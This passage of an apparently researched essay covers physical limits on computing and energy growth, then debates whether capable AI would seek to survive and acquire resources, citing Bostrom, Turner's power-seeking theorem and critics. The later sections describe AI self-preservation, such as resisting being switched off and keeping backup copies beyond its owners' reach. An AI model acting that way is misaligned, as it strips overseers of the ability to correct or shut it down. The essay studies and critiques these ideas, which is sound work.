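where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. One kilogram in a one-litre sphere could hold no more than 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

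Lloyd estimates the limits on speed and memory for an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To estimate its memory, Lloyd treats the litre as full of radiation with the same total energy. This radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvins and could store 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, far fewer than the Bekenstein bound allows. At full speed, each bit could change about 10¹⁹ times a second.

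Squeezing the laptop into a black hole would leave its speed the same and cut its memory to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly the Bekenstein bound at that size. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that gravity makes Lloyd's speed limit a thousand times stricter when the parts of a computer work side by side, and a billion times stricter when they work one after another.

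Nobody knows how to build a laptop like this. Even if only about one operation in ten billion went wrong, the laptop would have to give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts to remove its errors, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Lloyd therefore also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, compared with about 10¹⁵ for NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

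Landauer's principle limits how much of this computing a machine could use, because erasing a bit releases heat. If each of those 10⁴⁰ operations erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine would therefore overheat long before it reached the limit on speed, unless nearly all its steps were reversible. If it solved that problem, a few kilograms would give it more computing power than humanity has ever had, and it would have little reason to want more matter unless its goal was insatiable.

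### One machine or many

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100 chip's clock, which ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Signals take much longer to cross a larger machine.

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross | Clock ticks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
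| 16 centimetres | 0.5 billionths of a second | 1 |
| 1 kilometre (a large data centre) | 3.3 millionths of a second | 6,100 |
| 12,700 kilometres (Earth) | 0.04 seconds | 78 million |
| 300 million kilometres (Earth's orbit) | 17 minutes | 1.8 trillion |

Lloyd measures how independently a computer's parts must work by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the machine by the time a bit takes to change. For the ultimate laptop, the ratio is about ten billion. Even in a machine that small, a bit on one side could change about ten billion times before a signal from the other side reached it.

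A machine as wide as Earth's orbit could not consult all its parts before each decision. It would have to let them act on their own, as an eighteenth-century trading company did with its representatives in India when letters took months to arrive. The parts might start with the same goals, but they would learn different things and could change themselves in different ways before they next exchanged information. They might then behave like many agents, which could end up competing with one another for energy.

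A machine can't be very large and also think quickly as a single mind. It could avoid this problem by staying small or thinking slowly. If it took one step a day, a 17-minute delay would hardly matter. Delay also doesn't by itself give the parts conflicting goals, and a machine that carefully controlled changes to its goals might stay united at any size.

### Computing forever on a finite supply

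In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a machine with a fixed store of energy to go on thinking forever by becoming ever colder and slower. An expanding universe cools, and by Landauer's formula, halving a machine's temperature halves the minimum energy it needs to erase each bit.

Suppose the machine uses half its initial energy in its first period of activity, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never adds up to more than 1, so the machine never runs out of energy. If its temperature also halves from one period to the next, each thought takes half as much energy as before. Every period then contains the same number of thoughts, so over infinitely many periods the machine has infinitely many thoughts.

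In Dyson's model, a machine at half the temperature thinks at half the speed, so each period needs twice as much waking time for the same amount of thinking. The machine also has to hibernate, because as it cools, its ability to radiate heat falls faster than its heat production. Halving its temperature halves the share of time it can spend awake, so each period lasts four times as long as the one before. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live this way forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

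Dyson's scheme needs a universe that keeps cooling towards absolute zero. In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that the scheme would fail if the cause is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every volume of empty space, because faint radiation with a constant temperature would then fill space forever. Their figures imply a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Starting from the present background temperature of 2.7 K, Dyson's machine could halve its temperature about a hundred times. After that each thought would use a fixed amount of energy, and the remaining energy would be enough for only a finite number of thoughts. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* also finds that no schedule of hibernation works with a cosmological constant, although one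 would work if the expansion were slowing down.

However, the energy of empty space may not be constant. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reviews measurements from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, that point to a change over time. The evidence reaches 4.2 standard deviations in one analysis but is considerably weaker with some sets of supernova data. If the expansion of the universe eventually stopped accelerating, the minimum temperature might disappear.

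Krauss and Starkman have other objections that would still hold. A hibernating machine needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. The machine can also gather only a finite number of particles, so its memory is finite. To keep having new thoughts, it must eventually erase old ones, even if its computing is otherwise reversible. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports Dyson's reply that the core of the scheme still works if the machine is analogue, meaning it stores information in continuously varying quantities instead of bits.

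Krauss and Starkman estimate that these limits would take at least 10⁵⁰ years to matter, so they can't force a machine to compete with anyone now. But a machine that can wait has a reason to save energy, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. A joule used at 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K can erase about 10³² times as many bits as a joule used at room temperature. A machine that wanted to do as much computing as possible over all time might use very little energy today and still object to anyone else using it.

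### How much a joule can teach

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) applies Landauer's principle to learning. It measures learning by how many bits of structure about its surroundings a system can store for each joule it uses. Structure here includes things like the rules of a language, but not random noise. For a system that keeps reusing the same memory at room temperature, the limit is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, which is also the maximum number of bits a joule can erase.

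This ceiling depends on which energy uses one counts. A machine with a supply of blank memory can learn by copying information into it reversibly, and if it does so slowly enough, it gives off almost no heat. But blank memory is a resource, because someone had to erase it. If one counts the energy used to erase it, the Landauer limit applies again.

To illustrate the accounting, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million adjustable numbers and the other with a billion. The larger model predicts text better, so using it to compress a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would save about 450 million bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so each extra joule saved about 0.1 bits.

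That figure is more than 10²¹ times below the ceiling, but the size of the gap means little. If Takahashi and Hayashi had used ten billion tokens, the same two models would have scored about one bit per joule. They acknowledge that the result depends on such conventions and recommend the measure for comparing systems under the same conditions. They also show that if prediction error falls with added computing in the usual way, each additional joule of training improves a model less than the last. They attribute these diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering, since present systems are far from the thermodynamic limit.

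### More ability from the same computing

The limits so far apply to how much a machine can compute, but its ability also depends on how well it uses that computing. A clerk looking for one name in an alphabetical list of a million will read half a million names on average if they start at the top. If they check the middle name instead, and keep halving the part of the list that could contain the right one, they need at most 20 looks.

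Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are also about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. A computer that had to examine every game before choosing its first move would therefore need roughly as many operations as the universe can have performed, but a phone can beat the world champion without examining them all.

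Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the amount of computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and lists software efficiency as a separate source of progress.

Improvements in method can also reach a limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the gains from tuning software to particular chips are always limited. If the chips spend half their time waiting for data, perfect tuning can only double their output. Similarly, no method that works only by comparing names can guarantee finding one among a million in fewer than 20 comparisons. But few of the problems that matter most to people have a known best method. A machine that had reached every limit on its hardware might keep getting better at the rest for a long time without using more energy.

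## How soon growth would meet Earth's limits on energy and heat

A machine that grows only by finding better methods may never need another power station, but one that keeps using more energy will eventually reach its planet's limits. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI could cause Earth to reach its energy limits in decades rather than millennia. They calculate when each limit would arrive if energy use kept growing by the same percentage every year.

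### One formula for five limits

The calculation starts from the world's present energy use, 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). If this grows at a rate r, then after t years it is

D = 633 × eʳᵗ

and it reaches a given limit after

t = k/r years

For a limit on yearly energy use, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that limit to present use. Earth receives about 8,600 times as much energy from the Sun as humanity uses, so k is 9.1 if the limit is all that sunlight. Energy use would reach this limit in 9.1/0.01, or 910, years at 1% annual growth and in 60 years at 15%.

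| Limit | k at 1% growth | Years at 1% | k at 15% growth | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 9.1 | 60 |
| Waste heat that would boil water | 10.0 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 67 |
| All the deuterium in the oceans | 19.3 | 1,930 | 22.0 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 30.6 | 204 |
| The speed of light | 43.6 | 4,360 | 35.5 | 237 |

The logarithm explains why enormous supplies add so little time. At 15% growth, a limit a thousand times higher arrives only 46 years later.

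Waste heat limits growth because nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Fusion, uranium and coal add heat that Earth would not otherwise have to lose, and Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. A warmer body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth warms until it loses as much heat as it gains. Nachtrieb and Smith set the limit on Earth's temperature at 373 K, the boiling point of water.

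Solar power mostly avoids this problem because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed Earth anyway. But Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight, and a civilisation that collected all incoming sunlight would absorb that share too. By the same heat balance, this would warm the planet by about 24 K.

Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. The oceans contain enough to supply the world for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. At 15% growth it would last 147 years, and half of it would be used in the last five years.

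To use the Sun's whole output, a civilisation would have to surround the Sun with orbiting collectors. After that, it could grow only by reaching other stars. If the volume of space it occupied grew by 15% a year, its radius would have to grow by 5% a year. At a radius of 20 light years, 5% is one light year, so the frontier would have to move at the speed of light. Beyond that radius, the civilisation could keep growing, but at less than 15% a year.

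### Heat that people would notice first

People would be in trouble long before the oceans boiled. Nachtrieb and Smith don't calculate when a smaller rise would occur, but one can do so with their heat balance:

extra heat = 3.83 million exajoules a year × [(T/T₀)⁴ − 1]

The first number is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, T₀ is the starting temperature and T is the new one. Suppose T₀ is 288 K, or 15 °C, Earth's average surface temperature. A rise of 3 K then takes extra heat equal to 4.2% of the absorbed sunlight, or about 162,000 exajoules a year. That is 256 times today's energy use, a level that 15% annual growth would reach in 37 years.

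Nachtrieb and Smith's equations imply an unstated starting temperature of about 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature Earth would have if its atmosphere trapped no heat. From that starting point, a 3 K rise requires 290 times today's energy use and comes after 38 years. At 1% growth, either version takes about 560 years.

These figures leave out climate feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. If feedbacks tripled the warming, a third as much extra heat would cause the same rise, which would come about seven years sooner at 15% growth. This warming would add to any from greenhouse gases. Today's waste heat adds only about 0.01 K.

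The 37-year figure also depends on large-scale fusion or energy from space, because at 15% growth the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium would run out after about 34 years.

Once the planet was 3 K warmer, energy use could still grow about 75-fold before water boiled, which would take another 29 years at 15% growth. Machines could keep computing for much of that time, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, given by Landauer's principle, is only about 30% higher at water's boiling point than at 15 °C. People couldn't adapt as easily, since they need crops and water. The temperature rise would reach 10 K by year 46.

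Waste heat from the machine could make Earth uninhabitable for humans while the machine was still growing and had all the energy it wanted. This changes the argument from scarcity, which usually assumes that the machine reaches its limit, runs short of something and turns to what humans have. Here, humans and the machine would compete for the planet's capacity to shed heat at a temperature people can live with, and the machine could use up that capacity without noticing a shortage.

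### Whether growth of 15% could last

All the early dates depend on the growth rate, which Nachtrieb and Smith assume. They take their 15% rate from the recent growth of data centres' electricity use and apply it to all the world's energy use. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.7 exajoules, less than 0.3% of the world's energy use.

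Total energy use is growing far more slowly. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity use grew by 3%, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, so total demand must have grown by about 1.3%. At that rate, waste heat would take more than 400 years to warm the planet by 3 K.

However, starting from the wrong amount of energy matters much less than whether the growth lasts. If data centres' electricity use grew by 15% a year and all other energy use stayed constant, the 3 K rise would come after about 77 years and the boiling limit after about 106. Starting with 360 times less energy delays each date by only 39 years.

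For the next few years, 15% a year is a reasonable forecast for growth in data centres' energy use. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises this to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). These figures imply growth of 14% to 16% a year. At that rate, energy use would double only once in five years, and it would take about 17 doublings for data centres alone to warm the planet by 3 K.

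Money would run short first unless data centres became vastly cheaper per unit of power or AI made the economy itself grow at an unprecedented rate. Asianet Newsable puts worldwide investment in data centres at $565 billion in 2025. If investment had to grow in step with energy use, it would reach about $60 quadrillion a year by the time of the 3 K rise, hundreds of times the size of today's world economy.

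Better efficiency has not stopped AI's electricity use from growing so far. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. People are using AI more, and some new uses, such as generating video or running AI agents on long tasks, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

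Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, gives a reason to think that text alone could not keep energy demand growing. Data centres already use enough electricity to generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. An AI agent that works for other agents doesn't need a human to read its output, so its demand for energy isn't limited by how much people can read.

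Efficiency may also improve more slowly. If today's kind of chip reaches its efficiency limit around 2039, as the estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu implies, more computing will then take proportionally more electricity, unless another kind of chip replaces it or better software reduces the computing each task needs.

Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that could slow AI's growth before it reached any physical limit. Rising electricity prices could make AI less profitable, for example, and developers could run out of good human-written text to train on, perhaps by 2032. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%.

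### Moving the computers into orbit

Orbital data centres would avoid some of these limits. A satellite in a suitable orbit has nearly constant sunlight and needs no connection to a power grid. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and that LoneStar Data Holdings also plans to compute in space. SpaceX's application mentions progress towards a civilisation that uses the Sun's whole output.

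Such a satellite would also release its heat in space and send only its results to Earth. The waste-heat limit would then no longer restrict the machine's growth, and the machine's heat would not affect people. Beaming the energy to computers on the ground would not avoid the problem, because the energy would still end up as heat on Earth.

Getting rid of heat in orbit takes a lot of material. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel at 300 K radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two faces combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator panels in addition to its solar panels.

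The plans show that companies take the idea seriously, but an application is weak evidence that orbital computing will be cheap enough to keep growth at 15%. Smith also works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from moving industry into space. It is also unclear whether a machine that could use resources in space would leave Earth's alone.

### Room for a surge

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether physical limits would prevent AI from causing explosive growth, which they define as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. Such growth could happen if AI could do most human work, since companies can build computers much faster than a population can raise workers.

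They agree that resources must eventually limit output, but argue that the limits are too distant to prevent the surge. By their figures, sunlight delivers 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts and humanity uses 4 × 10¹³, so energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly a hundredfold expansion. At 30% a year, output would take about 18 years to grow a hundredfold, so there would be time for a surge even if each unit of output kept using as much energy and land as it does now.

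Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think shortages of land, energy or equipment are unlikely to block explosive growth, though they say the surge might be short or stop before growth reaches 30%. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Their energy figures are cautious. Nachtrieb and Smith count about four times as much sunlight and half as much energy use, which leaves room for 8,600-fold growth. Waste heat wouldn't prevent a hundredfold surge either. Even if all the new energy came from fusion, the heat would warm the planet by a little over 1 K, before feedbacks.

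The two papers are compatible because a limit can be too distant to prevent a surge but close enough to end it within a lifetime. Neither paper shows that people would keep what they need. Most of the land that Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold expansion would use is now farmland, pasture, forest or other open country. Their calculation shows that a growing machine economy would have enough land for a while, but people could run out of farmland much sooner.

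The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies that economic limits would slow the surge before physical limits did. It cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep growth steady. Erdil and Besiroglu already include an estimate from the same research, and answer that AI could supply researchers fast enough to compensate. The Foundation doubts that the returns to research would stay as high as that estimate once AI researchers became abundant. It expects AI to cause a series of S-shaped spurts of growth, which could add up to a dramatic but temporary speed-up.

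Its other objection is that someone has to want the output. The comedian Jay Leno owns more cars than most people could afford, but he has only 24 hours a day to drive them. This is a good reason to expect limits on an economy that serves human consumers. But a machine with an insatiable goal would also be a consumer, and it could always use another power station.

### Ceilings and bottlenecks

The main limits on AI in 2026 are bottlenecks, which are temporary shortages that money, time or permission can relieve. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging, with delays measured in years. The world uses less than an eight-thousandth as much energy as it receives from the Sun, but data centres can't run on sunlight until someone has turned it into electricity and delivered it.

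The delays arise because some parts of the system take longer to build than others. Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* reports that a data centre takes two or three years, a high-voltage line or substation about twice as long, and a plan to expand the grid 10 to 15 years. Manufacturers used to deliver power transformers in 6 to 12 months and now take 24 to 48. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that power plants, storage sites and large electricity users with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections. That is 50 times the combined capacity that 93 large AI data centres tracked by the IEA will have when complete.

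Other obstacles are political. The IEA says communities are opposing data centres and planning authorities are struggling with the number of applications. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, companies have proposed far more data-centre capacity than the grids could support at peak demand. Asianet Newsable quotes the IEA's warning that not all of this capacity will be built.

These shortages show that competition can begin long before growth reaches Earth's limits on energy and heat. A transformer that goes to a data centre can't also go to a new housing estate. Of the 21 large AI data centres that Kauf counts as under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, so many may share regional grids with those cities. For now, though, the competition is mostly over who gets connected first and what they pay, and factories can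 make more transformers.

Power shortages can also protect people from the more distant limits on heat and land, because data centres that can't get power don't add heat. If a capable machine found ways to build turbines, chips and power lines much faster, it would relieve today's shortages and bring those limits closer.

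## Whether self-awareness brings a wish to survive and grow

Shortages of power or land lead to competition only if the machine wants to keep existing and growing. A machine can be self-aware without this wish, though the everyday version of the argument treats the wish as part of self-awareness. The term "self-awareness" can mean conscious experience, a working model of oneself, or a preference for continuing to exist, and each can occur without the other two.

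The argument from scarcity depends on a machine having a model of itself and a preference for continuing to exist, but not on it feeling anything. These three traits can occur separately. A laptop that predicts its battery will last 40 minutes has a crude working model of itself, but it presumably feels nothing and has no preference about what happens after that. A newborn baby presumably feels cold and hunger, but it can't plan with a model of itself and has no preference about being alive next year. A bacterium swims away from poison as if it preferred to continue existing, but it has no brain with which to feel anything or model itself.

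A chatbot's statement that it fears being switched off is weak evidence of any of the three, because chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of the fear of death. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats such reports as learned patterns of language and focuses on introspection in a purely functional sense, as a system's ability to simulate its own workings.

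### How much self-knowledge improvement requires

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system can keep building on its improvements to itself only if it has this ability. They start from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann took up in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have had descendants more complex than they were. Von Neumann designed a machine with a builder, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The copier duplicates the blueprint, the builder makes a new machine from one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. The new machine can then reproduce too, passing on any useful accidental change in the blueprint. Von Neumann thought that below some critical level of complexity, each generation would be simpler than the last.

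Zhang and colleagues propose a program that contains a description of itself. It simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result, rewrites its own code and starts the new version. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs can exist. The "introspection threshold" is the point at which a system first has this structure, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that no system below it can keep improving itself without outside help.

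Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that current language models have crossed this threshold. The models can judge their own abilities to some extent, but they are weak at predicting their own behaviour and do not reliably find their own errors. The evidence on prediction is mixed. One experiment in their review found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Another, on 21 models, found no such advantage when models judged grammar. There is also no sign that deployed models can read or change their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some AI agents rewrite the code around the model, but they do not change the model itself.

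The theorems behind the conjecture concern complete self-modification, in which a program could eventually turn itself into any other program. A machine could improve a great deal without being able to change everything about itself. Human researchers have made AI much better with only a rough understanding of their own brains, and an AI could likewise design a better successor without fully understanding itself. The threshold therefore more plausibly applies to programs that rewrite themselves than to capability growth in general.

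Becoming self-aware wouldn't give a machine a wish to survive. The machine scores its simulated future by whatever standard it has, which need not include its own survival.

### Goals that make survival useful

If the wish doesn't come from the self-model, it might come from the machine's goals, as it does for Omohundro's chess robot. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects any sufficiently advanced system to have drives to protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers counteract them. Another such drive is to model its own operation. On this account, self-awareness and the wish to survive appear together because the same goals make both useful, not because self-awareness causes the wish.

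Bostrom gives the general argument. Almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. But an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, and more intelligence, better technology and more resources would usually help too. We can therefore predict some of what a machine would want without knowing its final goal.

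According to Bostrom, an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, especially if thinking uses a lot of resources. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. A machine in a similar position would have a reason to survive but no reason to become more capable.

The case for physical growth is broader, since a machine can nearly always use extra energy and matter to run faster, build backups or strengthen its defences. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to work out better ways to run the planet and to guard it more securely.

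### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose a robot can spend the rest of time in the workshop, in the garden, in the library or switched off. If it is designed to maximize its average reward in the long run, it will choose the outcome with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and "switched off" gets the highest reward in only six of them. The robot therefore avoids shutdown in three-quarters of cases, even if nobody has given it a fear of death. With a thousand outcomes, it avoids shutdown in 99.9% of cases.

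The theorem generalises this count to any set of rewards. If the agent has at least one state besides shutdown that it could stay in, at least as many ways of assigning those rewards to states favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. Most rewards make it best to avoid the ghosts, even rewards that are nothing like the game's own score, because dying leads to a single "game over" screen while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open.

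They also define an agent's power in a state s as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the present state, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from now on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The average is over many possible sets of rewards, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

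If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose freely among n places has n/(n + 1). The second place adds 0.17, while the hundredth adds 0.0001. On these assumptions, an agent gains a lot by staying on and very little by adding options when it already has many. The gains would not shrink like this for an agent whose reward kept rising with the resources it held.

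### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its world, and the result about shutdown assumes that the agent maximises only its average reward over unlimited time. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, which training rarely produces because it adjusts a system only until it does well on the tasks it practises. The system may also learn to pursue something other than its reward. In one experiment, developers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

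Counting all the shuffled rewards equally is another large assumption, since developers don't choose rewards at random. If the robot's developer deliberately gives shutdown the highest reward, it makes no difference that 18 of the 24 arrangements would have made the robot avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, though they expect their main conclusions to apply to less idealised agents. They also note that developers may find it hard to specify a reward that creates no bad incentives. But they only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from anyone else. Their theorem therefore gives much better support for a wish to survive than for a wish to grow at humans' expense.

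### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To threaten humanity, a machine would have to want power so much that it was willing to disempower humanity permanently to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without obliterating every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about their rivals' people.

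Thorstad also objects to how states are counted in Turner and colleagues' theorem. Suppose that instead of switching off, the robot can enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there over staying in the world. We could then make dangerous machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sophisticated machine would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is not good evidence about shutdown either.

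This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which relies on cause and effect. A robot that wants to deliver parcels can't deliver them from Dreamland, however many sheep it counts there. Bostrom's argument applies more narrowly, though, because under it a machine has a reason to survive only if its goal still needs work and the machine is the one to do it.

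Gallow tests the idea with decision theory, by supposing that a superintelligence's desires are random and asking which choices it would then tend to make. The machine would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If the machine's only goal were to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk. Similarly, being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

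Defenders sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get these things with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that a sacrifice involves something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the machine's desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that Gallow still finds a tendency to keep choices open. A machine that is off usually has no choices, so this tendency will often favour survival in practice. It less clearly favours getting rid of people. As Thorstad notes, Gallow argues that a world without humans might offer a machine fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with.

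*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this idea predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. In other cases, we may need to know what the agent wants before we can tell which of its options gives it more power. There is therefore less reason to expect a wish to grow in a machine with many rivals than in one that could take everything.

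### Instincts and backups

Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article that evolution gave humans, but not AI, a drive to dominate. Turner and colleagues cite the article as an example of the view that people who fear power-seeking AI are projecting human traits onto machines. Similarly, Simon argues in *Will computers revolt?* that a thinking machine would have a drive for self-preservation only if someone programmed it in.

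This is a good objection to the idea that any intelligent machine would naturally want to rule. But even without a survival instinct, the chess robot would have a reason to stop someone from unplugging it. Some machines might even have evolved motives. Bostrom points out that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that human's motives.

A machine's reason to resist being switched off also depends on how its goal is set up. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) describes earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on a machine that has the same interests as its owner but knows that the owner may have better information. Such a machine can choose to let the owner keep control of the off switch, since an owner who decides to use it probably has a good reason.

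Simon also argues that a machine with proper backups is practically immortal, so it doesn't need to care what happens to its hardware. A machine that resisted replacement would be a nuisance to its developers, who would have no reason to keep building machines like it.

Bostrom agrees that software which can copy itself may not care much about any particular computer. It would still need to protect its goal, because a future copy with a different goal won't finish the work. Backups also help only if someone runs them in time, and a backup that the machine's owners restore on Monday can't finish a project due on Sunday. If the owners can delete or alter the backups, the machine has a reason to keep some copies out of their reach. Those copies need storage and power, so a machine that relies on backups may care less about any one computer but want more hardware overall.

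*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the assumption that a rational agent must protect its goals. Rationality requires an agent to take the steps needed to achieve the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. If that is right, a machine could let its developers change its goal without being irrational. Gallow's results suggest that it would still tend to resist, because most desires picked at random are better served if the machine keeps them. Both can be true, because a machine can tend to do something that rationality doesn't require.

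### When enough is never quite enough

How many resources a machine would take depends on whether its goal can be fully met. "Make as many paperclips as possible" can never be fully met, because more metal always allows more paperclips. "Make one million paperclips" looks achievable, and a machine that had made them would seem to have no further use for resources, or even for its own survival.

Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests otherwise, because the machine can always check its work again. Gans reports that Bostrom makes the same point about a goal of a million paperclips. If the machine needs at least a million, it can make spares in case it has miscounted. If it needs exactly a million, a spare would spoil the result, so it may keep spending resources forever on better ways to count and inspect the ones it has.

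The strength of this argument depends on how much the machine loses by making each extra check. Suppose it is 99% sure it has succeeded after making the paperclips, and each check removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the machine loses nothing by checking, it never has a reason to stop. If it loses a millionth of the value of success with each check, it stops after four. If the loss is a thousand times smaller, it stops after seven.

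Even a tiny drawback to taking more resources is therefore enough to make a machine with a satiable goal stop when it has enough. But it has to be a drawback by the machine's own standards. If people need the electricity and the machine gives no weight to what they need, their need gives it no reason to hold back.

Developers might instead tell the machine to stop as soon as it is 99.9% sure. This would end the checking, but it wouldn't limit what the machine did to reach 99.9%. A plan that took over every steelworks in the country might pass the test as easily as a plan that used one small factory. To prevent this, developers would also have to limit the resources the machine uses.

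### A reason not to build a successor

Even an insatiable machine might choose to stop growing. The economist Gans models a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take whatever the weak have. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength but can use resources to gain some. If becoming strong enough to rob the next person always takes fewer resources than that person owns, the AI keeps going until it has taken everything.

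Gans then assumes instead that the AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, so gaining power requires an AI whose goal is power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem that humans had with the paperclip AI. The new AI would be stronger, would have a different goal and would take everything, including the resources set aside for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the power-seeking AI switched off, so that it can still make some paperclips. It would still switch on AIs that do research, because it could control them by withholding resources.

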